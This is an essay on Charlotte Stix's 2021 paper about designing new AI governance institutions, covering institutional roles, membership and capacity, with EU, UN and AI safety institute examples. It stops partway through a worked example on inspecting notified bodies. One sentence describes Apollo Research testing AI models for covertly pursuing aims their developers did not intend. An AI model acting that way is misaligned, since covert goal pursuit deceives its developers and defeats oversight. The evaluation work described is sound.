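# Charlotte Stix on building new institutions for AI governance

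## The paper and its case for designing institutions early

AI governance steers how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, technical standards and voluntary principles. It depends on organisations that write these rules, check compliance and revise the rules when the technology changes. In *Foundations for the future*, Stix (2021) wrote about these organisations, particularly those that governments had not yet founded. She groups the decisions their founders face under three questions: what the body is for (purpose), who belongs to it and how far its jurisdiction reaches (geography), and what equipment and people it has (capacity). *AI and Ethics* published the paper online on 29 September 2021 and included it in the third issue of its 2022 volume (pages 463–476). Stix wrote it for people who would help set up new institutions and for researchers who study how to do so,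 and she hoped to reach both while plans could still change.

Charlotte Stix was then a doctoral researcher in philosophy and ethics at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. According to a biography from that year, INFORMATIK 2021's *Charlotte Stix*, she had most recently coordinated the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the advisory panel that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Earlier, in the Commission's robotics and AI unit, she had overseen €18 million of projects and contributed to the EU's AI strategy, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Charlotte Stix*. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Supervised Work* lists her thesis on AI governance in the EU and beyond under April 2023. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, she is now the company's Chief Governance Officer. Apollo tests advanced AI models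 for signs that they covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend.

### Europe in 2021

When Stix wrote, the international forums that dealt with AI worked mainly through soft governance, meaning non-binding principles and norms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had its AI Principles, and the G7 was working on shared ethical principles. The Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members, ran working groups to strengthen common norms. The European Commission had a diplomatic channel for cooperating with countries such as Japan, Canada and Singapore. Stix thought these forums were well placed for soft governance, but she saw growing pressure for binding rules, partly because of the range of problems AI could cause and how fast it was developing.

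The European Commission gave a blunter reason in the impact assessment for its draft AI law. It predicted that companies would go on adopting ethical principles to reassure customers, but the people affected by AI systems cannot enforce those principles, and no outside regulator has the power to check whether companies follow them.

The European Commission is the EU's executive and, in almost every field, the only body that may propose EU laws. Its proposals go to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit. These two bodies can amend a proposal before they pass or reject it. An EU agency is a separate organisation with its own staff and budget, which does specialised work under a founding law.

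The European Commission published its draft AI Act, *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (artificial intelligence act)* (2021), on 21 April 2021. Apart from bans, its strictest requirements applied to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The Commission wanted these systems checked both before and after sale. Before sale, companies would assess for themselves whether many of these systems met the requirements. Where the AI was a safety component of a product that already needed outside inspection, such as certain medical devices, a notified body would assess it. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to test and certify. After sale, national market surveillance authorities would check the systems. According to the Commission, they could inspect systems, demand documents and source code, order products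 off the market and impose penalties.

The European Audiovisual Observatory noted in a summary of the proposal that each member state would designate national authorities to apply the Act. A European AI Board would coordinate among them. Stix expected some existing authorities to receive a wider remit and new notified bodies to appear as demand for assessments grew. The draft did not provide for a single EU agency in charge of AI.

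The European Parliament had been raising that idea for four years. In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017), it asked the Commission to consider creating a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. The agency would supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to public authorities, monitor uses of robots across sectors and recommend regulation where needed. The Parliament also asked the Commission to examine whether such an agency should run a register of advanced robots. The Commission could refuse these requests but had to give reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

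A second resolution followed in February 2019. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, members now envisaged a regulator that would classify algorithms by their potential for harm, investigate suspected human rights breaches, and approve or reject proposed uses of algorithmic decision-making in the most sensitive fields.

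Stix reads both resolutions as calls to establish an agency, but each time the Parliament asked only that others consider one. The agency they describe also changed within two years from an adviser to a gatekeeper, which helps show why Stix puts the question of purpose first.

SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, also proposed an agency in *A European Agency for AI* (2020), with an organisation chart that included a management board, an executive director and a committee for conformity and risk assessment. The project urged the EU institutions to write the agency into the coming AI law and to get it working quickly, as a pilot if necessary. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues mention in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that some member states had also called for an agency.

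From the Parliament's stance, and from the sheer number of bodies and procedures that the AI Act would bring with it, Stix concluded that it was "not unlikely" that a European AI Agency would be on the horizon within ten years, so by about 2031. The forecast is soft at both ends, because something on the horizon need not yet exist. For her purposes that hardly mattered. She wanted an example likely enough to be worth planning for and distant enough that advice could still alter its shape, and she tries out each of her institutional roles on this hypothetical agency. (The European AI Office, which the EU has since created inside the Commission, is a different thing.)

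### Why early designs matter

Stix's argument starts from the move towards binding rules. She expects countries to need increasingly specialised institutions as they turn to regulation, standards and certification. A law that sets requirements for products needs people who can test products against them, whereas a forum can agree on principles with just meetings and a small secretariat. The Commission's impact assessment supports her expectation. In it, the Commission warned that existing authorities might struggle to audit AI systems because the systems are opaque, and that they might lack money or powers over firms outside their jurisdiction. It added that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to accumulate.

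That is good evidence of a need for skills and legal powers, but weaker evidence for new organisations, because the Commission planned to give much of the work to existing market surveillance authorities. Stix's case for new organisations therefore also depends on a cautious claim that building an institution fit for the task might be quicker, cheaper and more effective overall than spending time and political goodwill on restructuring an old one. She thinks a new body is most likely to be worthwhile where a particular sector or aspect of AI governance needs specialists and the amount of work is set to grow. She cites a 2018 article by Alter and Raustiala for the point that adding an institution can be easier than changing or dismantling one that handles a problem badly.

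In 2018, Wallach and Marchant called for an international committee to coordinate AI governance, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith called for an international regulatory agency. In 2020, Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi proposed a coordinating committee under the G20, the group of major economies. Stix builds on these proposals by considering how to set up such a body in practice.

Her next premise is that institutions are hard to change once they exist. She adopts the outlook of historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains institutions by the circumstances and order in which people founded and altered them. Its adherents hold that politics produces institutions, which then shape later politics. A related idea is path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives difficult or unlikely, even when nobody intended to rule them out. Stix adds that large international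 institutions in particular have trouble adjusting to new concerns or replacing the processes their founders gave them.

Rigidity does harm mainly when an institution's founders can't foresee the conditions it will face, and Stix argues that governments can't foresee how AI will develop. Experts disagree about the path of AI over the coming decades, and because the technology spreads into so many fields, she considers it difficult or impossible to say now which governance frameworks will be necessary later. Governments that face a sudden change also tend to use the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is faster than making new ones.

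Stix concludes that the bodies founded in these years will constrain or catalyse later policy. Suppose the EU founded an agency only to collect statistics on AI. It would employ statisticians and have no legal right to enter a company or demand its files. If a dangerous system then appeared, governments in a hurry might well turn to the agency because it was the only EU body dedicated to AI, but it could do little beyond collecting statistics on the system. Stix argues that deciding not to found any institution also has lasting effects of this kind.

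### An objection from the same premises

An objection can be inferred from Stix's own premises, though it is not a published criticism. She recommends building new institutions partly because old ones resist reform. But if founding choices persist as strongly as path dependence implies, an institution that a government creates today will itself resist reform in 2035, and later governments will have the same reason to create another. If this happens often enough, the field will be crowded with organisations, each designed for the concerns of the year it was founded.

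Uncertainty about AI makes the problem harder. Stix treats it as a reason to think carefully before founding an institution, but if nobody can say which frameworks the future will need, as she believes, careful thought may not pick the right design. She does at least argue against waiting, because governments that wait will have to improvise with whatever they have when trouble comes.

A fuller answer would make ease of revision a design goal. Legislators could write a founding law that lapses unless they renew it, or a mandate that names a problem and leaves the methods open. SHERPA's idea of starting with a pilot could also make revision easier, although pilot projects acquire staff and defenders like any other organisation. Stix comes closest to such an answer when she asks how quickly particular kinds of institution could change course.

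The strength of the objection depends on how rigid institutions are. The works Stix cites on this point include one on the G7 and one on the International Labour Organization, both of which are intergovernmental. An EU agency is established by an EU law, which the Parliament and the Council can usually amend without the consent of every member state, so the agency may be easier to change than a body established by treaty. Stix does not compare the two, and her case for care at the founding is stronger for an international organisation than for the European agency she uses as her example.

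### What the paper leaves out

Stix considers only new institutions that governments set up, though she says this implies nothing about the importance of non-governmental organisations. She leaves out existing institutions that evolve into a role in AI governance or that governments repurpose for it. Yet much of her argument rests on the claim that founding an institution may be quicker and cheaper than reforming one, and she gives no worked case or cost figures to support it. Her study will therefore be of little help to an official who is still choosing between a new agency and a new department in an old one, but it will help a good deal more once the official has chosen the agency.

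Stix does not rank the designs she describes. She thinks the best combination depends on each reader's values and expectations about AI, and on the political, social and economic climate in which the founders work. She also does not present purpose, geography and capacity as a complete list of what founders must consider. She grants that any new institution for AI will have a geopolitical side, but she sets aside cooperation theory, the study of when parties with competing interests will work together. That omission matters little for an EU agency, whose member states are already bound by treaty and a common body of law, but it matters more for a worldwide body, because the states whose AI industries matter most may decline to join.

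## Choosing what the institution is for

Stix gives more space to purpose than to her other two questions combined. She describes four roles a new institution could take and suggests that they could also form a chain, with complexity, power and impact increasing along it.

| Role | What it produces | Possible job for a European AI Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Agreement and joint work among its members | Aligning the national bodies that apply the AI Act |
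| Analyser | Data and conclusions for decision-makers | Finding out where checks on high-risk systems are slow |
| Developer | Policy proposals ready for adoption | Proposing new entries for the list of high-risk systems |
| Investigator | Findings on who follows binding rules | Checking that notified bodies apply equal standards |

### The coordinator

A coordinator aligns the work of its members or of other bodies. In 2021, ethical guidelines for AI were multiplying, and separate groups were designing certification schemes and testing procedures or trying to define "meaningful human control", the idea that a person should keep real authority over what a system does. A coordinator would help such groups learn from one another and avoid duplicating work. It could also handle some of their administration.

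The closest models Stix finds are intergovernmental organisations such as the United Nations, the G20 and NATO, though she acknowledges that they also do much else. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities, is a clearer example.

Stix argues that a coordinator has power even though it should have no political agenda of its own. Whoever runs it decides which countries may join and which efforts it takes up, and it will promote whatever its members agree on. Countries outside it have no say, even when the members' AI systems affect them. Members can lose out too. If five governments each have a procedure for testing medical AI and the coordinator settles on an approach close to three of them, the other two lose its support. Stix expects well-funded efforts to dominate the common position, and their backers can afford to hedge by joining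 several coordinating bodies.

Open membership would bring in more views, but members would need longer to reach a common understanding before acting on it. A coordinator can also take on too many topics to handle any of them well. The founding members choose the first topics, which gives them an advantage over later members, and the voting rules they write determine how easily the coordinator can change course. Stix's example of a reason to change course is the COVID-19 pandemic, when existing concerns about the privacy and security of technological tools suddenly needed a joint response across borders.

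As a coordinator, the European AI Agency would have the 27 member states as its founding members, which settles who can join until another country enters the EU. This membership would not help the agency act quickly, and Stix recalls that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the EU to a tanker and a single country to a speedboat. The agency could take over the Coordinated Plan on AI, under which the Commission and the member states align their AI strategies and pool resources. Stix would rather have it work on the AI Act, because the Commission already leads the plan. The agency would then coordinate all the national bodies involved in the Act, or just one kind, such as the notified bodies.

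She also wants this agency to monitor and supervise activities under the Act, which is more than coordination. An agency with a modest budget can arrange meetings of 27 national authorities, but it can supervise them only if the law obliges them to answer its questions.

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, audited the Coordinated Plan and judged that the Commission's coordination with member states on AI had had only "limited effects". The Commission lacked the necessary governance tools and information. It had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed, and nobody could tell how much each government would contribute to the EU's investment targets. The audit did not cover the AI Act, so it doesn't test the coordinator Stix prefers. But the Commission had too little influence over the governments it was coordinating, while Stix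 worries mostly about a coordinator having too much influence over outsiders. Her advice to avoid overlap would also have left the plan with a struggling coordinator, though a new agency without better tools would presumably have struggled too.

### The analyser

An analyser collects information and draws new conclusions from it for decision-makers. It might compare what governments have done about AI and point out the gaps, as the Commission did when it reviewed the Coordinated Plan in 2021. It might track technical progress, as Stanford University's AI Index does, or set out the risks and opportunities of AI in particular sectors, as the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did in its AI Barometer. Stix's best example of a whole institution with this role is the European Parliament's Think Tank, whose staff write studies and briefings for members of the Parliament, both on request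 and in response to events. She also mentions AI Watch, through which the Commission's Joint Research Centre follows AI research, industry and policy across the EU.

Founders can set up an analyser to meet one identified need or to answer whatever questions decision-makers bring. An analyser with a single subject can quickly become expert in it. One with a general remit can move from cars to hospitals to computing power as demand shifts, but it will often need time to find outside experts.

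The founders must also consider who supplies the information. Public data cause little trouble, but for anything else the analyser has to trust companies or ministries to provide complete and accurate material. Stix sees a particular risk where the supplier is also the client. A client can also steer a study by choosing the question. If a health ministry asks how hospitals could adopt diagnostic software faster, the analyser may never examine whether the software is good enough to adopt.

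A report might only list problems that several countries share, or it might contain requirements that the client must act on. Stix notes that an analyser gains influence as decision-makers become more likely to adopt its work, and that this again raises the question of its political and financial independence. People have more reason to pressure an institution whose reports affect decisions.

Stix sketches several analysers for the EU. An independent agency might discover that there were too few notified bodies to assess some high-risk AI systems promptly, and recommend more. An agency that worked on request would instead supply the Commission and the member states with surveys of AI use, statistics on compliance or comparisons between countries, but it would be less likely to notice problems nobody had asked about. She also suggests an observatory to measure and forecast AI progress, map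 the supply chains behind AI technologies, including computing power, and monitor the effects of deployed systems.

However, the agency would need to know how long each notified body takes to find the slow assessments, and those bodies have no obvious reason to publish their delays. Stix discusses legal rights to information only for the investigator, but her independent analyser would probably need some such rights too.

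### The developer

A developer writes policy proposals that decision-makers can put into practice. If there were a shortage of notified bodies, an analyser would report it, while a developer would propose which institutions should fill the gap and how they could do so in time. Many think tanks write such proposals, and politicians ignore many of them. Stix's developer would have enough political standing that decision-makers would probably adopt its proposals.

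No existing institution fits the role Stix has in mind. In the UK, departments, agencies and senior officials share the work of developing policy, and in the EU the Commission shares it with other institutions and the member states. The draft AI Act came largely from the Commission, which had already explored the risks and supported the experts who wrote the ethics guidelines. This provided continuity, but Stix wants more distance from government, so that proposals are "not only wanted but also needed". She imagines an external institution that would act as a circuit breaker, looking for blind spots on its own initiative as well as answering requests.

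Such a body would have to keep up with a fast-moving field, and Stix thinks its founders would need to work through many future scenarios before settling its design. She also recommends a mandate that outlasts the election cycle, drawing on the experience of commissioners for future generations, whom a few governments appointed to speak for people not yet born. She writes that governments found the role hard to add to structures that had other purposes, and that most attempts soon failed.

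Her source is *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024), a 2018 study republished in a later anthology. It compared six institutions that represented future generations, three of which had a commissioner. Israel's commissioner, whose office opened in 2001, could initiate bills and in effect veto them. Nobody appointed a successor when the five-year term ended, and members of parliament complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Hungary's commissioner started in 2008, took on over 200 substantive legal cases a year and could order a stop to activities that damaged the environment, with police enforcement if needed. A new governing party then merged the office with three others and cut its powers and budget. The Welsh commissioner had only just begun work. The other three institutions, in Finland,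 Scotland and Singapore, were all still running, so Stix's "most" is fair for the commissioners but too pessimistic for the whole group.

Finland's Committee for the Future, which dates from 1993, has lasted longest. It has 17 members of parliament from all parties and almost no formal power, yet the government has tended to adopt its responses to official reports on the country's future. Jones and colleagues conclude that an institution with no power is useless, but that politicians tend to reject one that receives too much power too early.

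Six cases from such different countries can't establish a rule, but they raise a problem for Stix's design. She wants a developer that is independent of politics and still gets its proposals adopted. The Finnish committee has gotten its proposals adopted, perhaps because politicians sit on it, while the commissioners in Israel and Hungary were more independent and did not last. A developer that can only propose threatens a parliament less than a body that can veto, so it might well last longer than Israel's commission did. Elected ministers would still need a reason to take its advice most of the time, which a long mandate doesn't give them.

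As a developer, the European AI Agency would be independent of the Commission and the member states, and would look for uses of AI that should be added to the list of high-risk systems. If landlords began to choose tenants with software that scored applicants on their social media posts, the agency would spot the practice, study it and propose an entry for the list, working with the Commission, the European AI Board and expert groups. This is a sensible job for a first developer because it is small and recurs. The agency could build a reputation on modest proposals before making any that governments would resent.

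### The investigator

An investigator checks whether governments, companies or other bodies follow binding rules. Stix thinks creating one is mostly justified only once such rules exist, since a watchdog can enforce little under voluntary principles. Her models include Amnesty International and the UN's Human Rights Council, but an agency can learn more from the official auditors among them, which are the European Court of Auditors, the European Ombudsman (who examines misconduct in the EU's administration) and the inspectors general who review US federal agencies.

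Founders could set up one investigator for all of AI and add teams as needed, or several small ones, each covering one sector or skill, under a coordinator. Stix doesn't choose between these options. The same choice arises internationally, between one central body and many national ones.

She is firmer about access to information. An investigator must be independent of the people it investigates but still see their files. If it relies on public data and voluntary cooperation, a company with something to hide can choose what to send. A legal right to demand internal documents makes this much harder. Stix adds that the breadth of the mandate matters. Investigators who oversee a whole law may have to justify each inquiry separately, while those who check whether certain companies meet one legal requirement know more clearly what they may ask for.

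The European models have strong legal rights to information. According to the European Parliament's *The European Ombudsman*, EU institutions must open their files to the Ombudsman unless they can show a need for secrecy, and their staff must testify. Article 257 of the EU's 2018 financial rules, in the chapter *External audit*, obliges EU institutions and recipients of EU money to give the Court of Auditors all the information it considers necessary. Even so, the auditors complain in *European Central Bank must allow full scrutiny of banking supervision* that they cannot properly audit the European Central Bank's supervision of other banks unless it changes its position on their access rights. They ask the Parliament and the Council to amend the law if necessary.

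Stix leaves open whether an investigator should also reprimand offenders or pass its findings to another institution. The Ombudsman relies on persuasion. An institution has three months to respond to the Ombudsman's recommendations, and if it rejects them, the Ombudsman can send a special report to the Parliament. US inspectors general have stronger powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), they can issue subpoenas, agency heads generally cannot block their inquiries, and their investigations of individuals can lead to prosecution or dismissal. When they review whole programmes, though, they make recommendations, as the Ombudsman does.

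An investigator who is fired loses all of these powers. President Trump fired 17 inspectors general days after he returned to office in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by neither telling Congress nor giving his reasons, CBS News reported. She did not reinstate those who had sued. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that the law requires 30 days' notice, and she did not consider the loss of 30 days' work an irreparable harm. Stix asks for an independent and impartial investigator but does not discuss who may dismiss its head. The Ombudsman has better protection, since only the EU's Court of Justice can remove the holder, at the Parliament's request, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the office. The founders of an AI agency would do well to spend as much time on the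 rules for dismissal as on access to documents.

The official models also have limited reach over private firms. The Ombudsman deals only with EU bodies, and the Court of Auditors and the inspectors general reach firms mainly where public money has gone. An investigator for AI would have to deal with companies regularly. A critical report to the Parliament may embarrass the Commission, but a software firm could ignore it.

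In Stix's European version, the agency would investigate the notified bodies to make sure that they all apply equally high standards. This is worth doing because a manufacturer could otherwise shop around for the most lenient assessor. The agency would sit above the member states and be independent of them, and it could open inquiries itself or at the request of individuals, groups and governments. But it would have to obtain test records from private assessors, and neither the Ombudsman nor the inspectors general are much of a model for that. The market surveillance authorities in the draft AI Act are probably a closer model, because they would have the right to demand documents and source code from companies.

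### Combining the roles

Stix expects real institutions to take on more than one role. A combined institution spends less time passing information between separate offices, and governments don't have to found a new body for each task. But she thinks a large institution may adapt to new problems more slowly than a network of independent ones.

The AI safety institutes, government bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced AI, match her expectation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies research, standards and cooperation as their core functions, with evaluations part of each. These functions do not include checking compliance with binding rules. In Stix's terms, such an institute is roughly an analyser that also does some of the work of a developer and a coordinator.

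Stix discusses two hybrids of her own. In the first, an analyser that has specialised in one subject could start to write proposals about it, or work closely with a developer. This seems natural, as the people who found the problem often understand it best. The second combines the developer and the investigator. Its staff would know exceptionally well what compliance with a measure looked like because they had written it, whereas a separate investigator might have to keep asking the developer for help.

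She gives this advantage but doesn't mention the obvious drawback that the hybrid would be policing its own rules. Suppose it writes a test for recruitment software, and every company's software passes but still rejects qualified women. The test is then at fault, and the people best placed to report it are colleagues of the people who wrote it. They may prefer to conclude that the companies cheated, or not to look very hard.

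The US Congress dealt with a similar problem when it passed the Inspector General Act in 1978. The Congressional Research Service quotes a Senate committee on "the inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors answer to the person whose programmes they audit. Inspectors general examine their own agency's programmes, while Stix's hybrid would examine other people's compliance, but the American solution would still suit the hybrid quite well. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they review, where they pick up the expertise that Stix values, and they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. A European agency could likewise house its investigators alongside its rule-writers if the investigators reported separately to the Parliament and had their own budget.

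### The missing enforcer

At the end of her discussion, Stix mentions a further role, enforcer, but puts it outside the scope of her paper. Her example is the European Court of Justice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a later typology, treats international rulemaking and enforcement as a separate category and includes an Advanced AI Governance Agency among its model institutions.

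The omission is understandable in a short paper, but founders who follow Stix's account would have to decide who acts on a violation before they could say what sort of investigator they needed. If a court is to fine a company based on the investigator's findings, the investigator needs evidence that will survive a legal challenge, and therefore lawyers and formal procedures. If the findings only go into a public report, the investigator can work faster and with fewer people.

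## Choosing the members, the equipment and the staff

An investigator can collect evidence only where a government has given it authority, and AI systems often cross national borders. Stix therefore treats many problems of AI governance as problems for several countries. Her second question is about geography, and the first part of it is whether a national institution is enough.

### When one country is enough

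For Stix, the choice between a national and a multi-country institution depends on the kind of AI system. Autonomous vehicles need infrastructure that works on both sides of a border. If a lorry drives itself from Rotterdam to Milan and every country on the way has its own braking test, the manufacturer must pass them all, and a change to one test could stop the lorry at the next border. Stix thinks a multi-country institution could give such countries common tests, protocols and laws. A national institution may be enough for software that one country uses in its own public services, such as a program that sorts applications for housing benefit, because the software stays more or less inside that country.

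This distinction depends on where people use a system, regardless of where its developer is. A Portuguese town council might buy its benefits software from an American company. The Portuguese authorities could tell the council to stop using it, but might struggle to find out how the company built it. So even a purely national use can give governments a reason to cooperate, at least on getting information.

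### Clubs and fragments

A multi-country institution can admit every state, only those in one region, or only those with something in common. Stix sees the appeal of a club of like-minded states, which can pool money and expertise and promote a shared approach abroad. She considers it reasonable for governments to join forces if they believe that their approach to AI is better for everyone than that of increasingly powerful rivals. Other countries may then sign up to show that they follow the same rules.

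But the members of such a club are often powerful already, and together they can drown out countries with other concerns. A government might join only because it fears being left out of the network others are building, even if the club's rules suit neither its industry nor its public. Admitting or refusing a new member can also become a political provocation. If governments avoid these problems by founding no common body, Stix expects many similar institutions that share little expertise and may have conflicting rules. She does not resolve this dilemma or say whose approach to AI is better.

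She points readers to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, in which Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look for answers in the history of other international agreements. They treat centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight and regulation of a set of AI issues.

A central body can be powerful. The World Trade Organization has so much authority that the drafters of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without such a body, agreements can work against each other. For years, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, in place of ozone-depleting chemicals. Centralisation also saves money, which matters most to poorer countries and civil society groups that can't send people to every meeting.

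However, large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs, while in talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues also call central bodies brittle, because lobbyists need to capture only one of them and a failure affects every issue it handles. Powerful interests can also capture scattered bodies, since they can afford to send representatives to all of them. Strict rules keep out the states whose participation matters most. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement accepted weak legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

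Governments and campaigners can also take an issue to whichever body suits them, which Cihon and colleagues call forum shopping. Rich countries did this when they moved intellectual property out of a UN trade body and eventually into the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also did it and got a treaty banning the weapons.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself, and that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. The history they describe is also a reason to revise Stix's dilemma slightly, because an institution open to everyone will probably be too weak to overpower others in the way she worries strong institutions would overpower outsiders.

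### The international bodies of 2026

The UN's two new AI bodies fit that expectation. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both in August 2025 and confined them to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It publishes a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and other interested parties meet for up to two days a year. According to the United Nations, neither body regulates or enforces anything. In Stix's terms, the panel is an analyser and the Dialogue is a coordinator, and each has about as little power as its role allows.

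The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue have gained very broad participation. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, objected even though the founders had given up binding powers. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Cihon and colleagues had warned that the real obstacle might be geopolitical, in which case no choice of structure would remove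 it.

The founders' resolution makes the bodies easy to revise by letting the General Assembly decide, in a 2027 review, whether to continue their terms of reference. This partly answers the worry that early designs become hard to change. Before then, the chairs of the second Dialogue must seek common ground on priorities. This will be difficult, because their predecessors reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

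The international network of AI safety and security institutes is much closer to Stix's like-minded club. It dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed its founding statement and were potential members, but the US government then announced that Kenya would take the last place for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. NIST, the US standards institute, said the aim was to harmonise the members' technical approaches and avoid duplicated work. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations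 driven forward*.

By the summer of 2026 the network had finished its first guidance for outside organisations that test AI models. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. The network's ten members agreed on technical detail in under two years, while the Dialogue has yet to settle its priorities. The guidance is only advice, but if testers everywhere adopt it, most countries will have had no say in how testers measure the models their citizens use. Kenya is the only African member, and China is not a member.

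On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found a separate organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Its aims of international cooperation and global AI governance overlap heavily with the UN's. The G7 has meanwhile moved towards a common framework for child safety among advanced economies, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes.

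The number of institutions has grown much as Stix feared, but there is less sign of conflict between them. They mostly produce reports, guidance and commitments, so they are unlikely to give a company contradictory orders. Attendance is the more immediate problem, because a ministry with two AI specialists can't follow meetings in Geneva, New York and Shanghai at once. A serious conflict could come later if rival organisations recommended different tests and their members wrote those tests into law.

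### Equipment

The UN panel has no laboratory, and its mandate is to summarise research that others have done. If developers don't publish something and no outsider has studied it, the panel has little to summarise. Its support staff must come from existing UN resources, supplemented by voluntary donations.

Stix's third question concerns capacity. She wants governance institutions to have their own computing power, data and testing facilities, so that they can measure AI progress and try out a proposal before recommending it. Otherwise companies may become the only source on what is technically possible, and they can use that position to shape the rules in their own interest. Suppose a ministry wants medical chatbots to flag uncertain answers, and every developer replies that this would make the chatbots useless. An institution with computers and a good set of medical questions could test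 that claim. Without such a test, the ministry would have to accept the claim or overrule the developers without knowing whether they were right.

Stix thinks some in-house capacity would considerably shift the balance between governments and technology companies. She thinks the companies might benefit too, because better-informed regulators would write fewer rules in a panic. She does not want governments to become technology companies themselves, or even necessarily to know as much as the companies do.

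Some governments have started to build this capacity. According to UK AISI, when the network of institutes met in Seoul in 2026, members presented their evaluation tools, including an engineering playbook that Britain's institute had just released. They also discussed problems they had had testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Officials who only read companies' reports would have had little to add to that discussion.

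Stix's list of equipment leaves out access to the models themselves. An institution that owns a supercomputer may still be able to test only the version a company sells to the public, with any safeguards the company has added. France's national evaluation institute, whose advice UK AISI summarises, says evaluators run short of access, time, computing power and expertise. It recommends that they first settle which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with tests that need few of these resources to see whether a longer study is worthwhile.

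If a French state institute has to ration its tests, most countries are in a worse position. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs of the first Global Dialogue observed that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can govern AI as well as which can develop it. A country that can't test models has to trust the companies or rely on a club that can test them. This adds to the pressure to join such a club, which worries Stix in her discussion of geography.

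### Staff

An institution can find people to use this equipment by calling on outside experts or by employing its own technical, legal and ethical specialists. The outsiders can form a loose network, such as the OECD's, or a formal panel, such as the High-Level Expert Group that Stix had coordinated. Stix recommends using both outsiders and staff. Outsiders can supply knowledge that an institution needs only occasionally, but someone on the staff has to know what to ask them. When a developer reports that a diagnostic program is highly accurate, for example, an employee with the right training will ask which patients it was tested on. Stix adds that employees need time to keep learning, since their expertise will otherwise go out of date.

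Stix wants a mix of social, ethnic and political backgrounds as well as professions, because AI affects so many parts of society that no single background is sufficient. This may be hard for an international institution, because its founding states usually expect a share of the posts and may fill them to suit their political agendas, with little thought for the skills the institution lacks. If 27 governments each filled two posts this way, the institution could hire 54 people without checking whether any of them can test a medical scanner.

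Stix suggests that outside experts could fill such gaps. This would help, but by her own argument outside experts are only as useful as the staff who question them, and the institution would have chosen those staff by quota.

The UN panel has a better rule, at least in principle. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so no country can dominate and no one is guaranteed a seat. The UN chose the 40 members from over 2,600 applicants, and they must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. The selection was still political. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the members because of Russia's nominee, who, according to Ukraine's representative, managed a leading state-owned bank. Limiting the number of members per nationality can't guarantee independence, so an institution also needs someone with the authority to act on disclosed conflicts of interest.

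### A worked example: inspecting the notified bodies

Stix says she will use the European AI Agency as her example for all three questions, but she develops it only for the question of purpose. The design below applies her framework to one version of the agency, the investigator that checks whether notified bodies assess AI products to equally high standards. The choices and numbers are illustrative and are not hers.

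**Members.** All 27 member states should belong to the agency. A product that passes in one of them can be sold in all of them, so one lenient assessor puts people across the EU at risk. A smaller group of enthusiastic governments would leave out the countries where a manufacturer might look for an easy certificate. The governments would sit on the agency's board and approve its budget, but they would not choose which assessors it inspects, because each government has authorised some of them.

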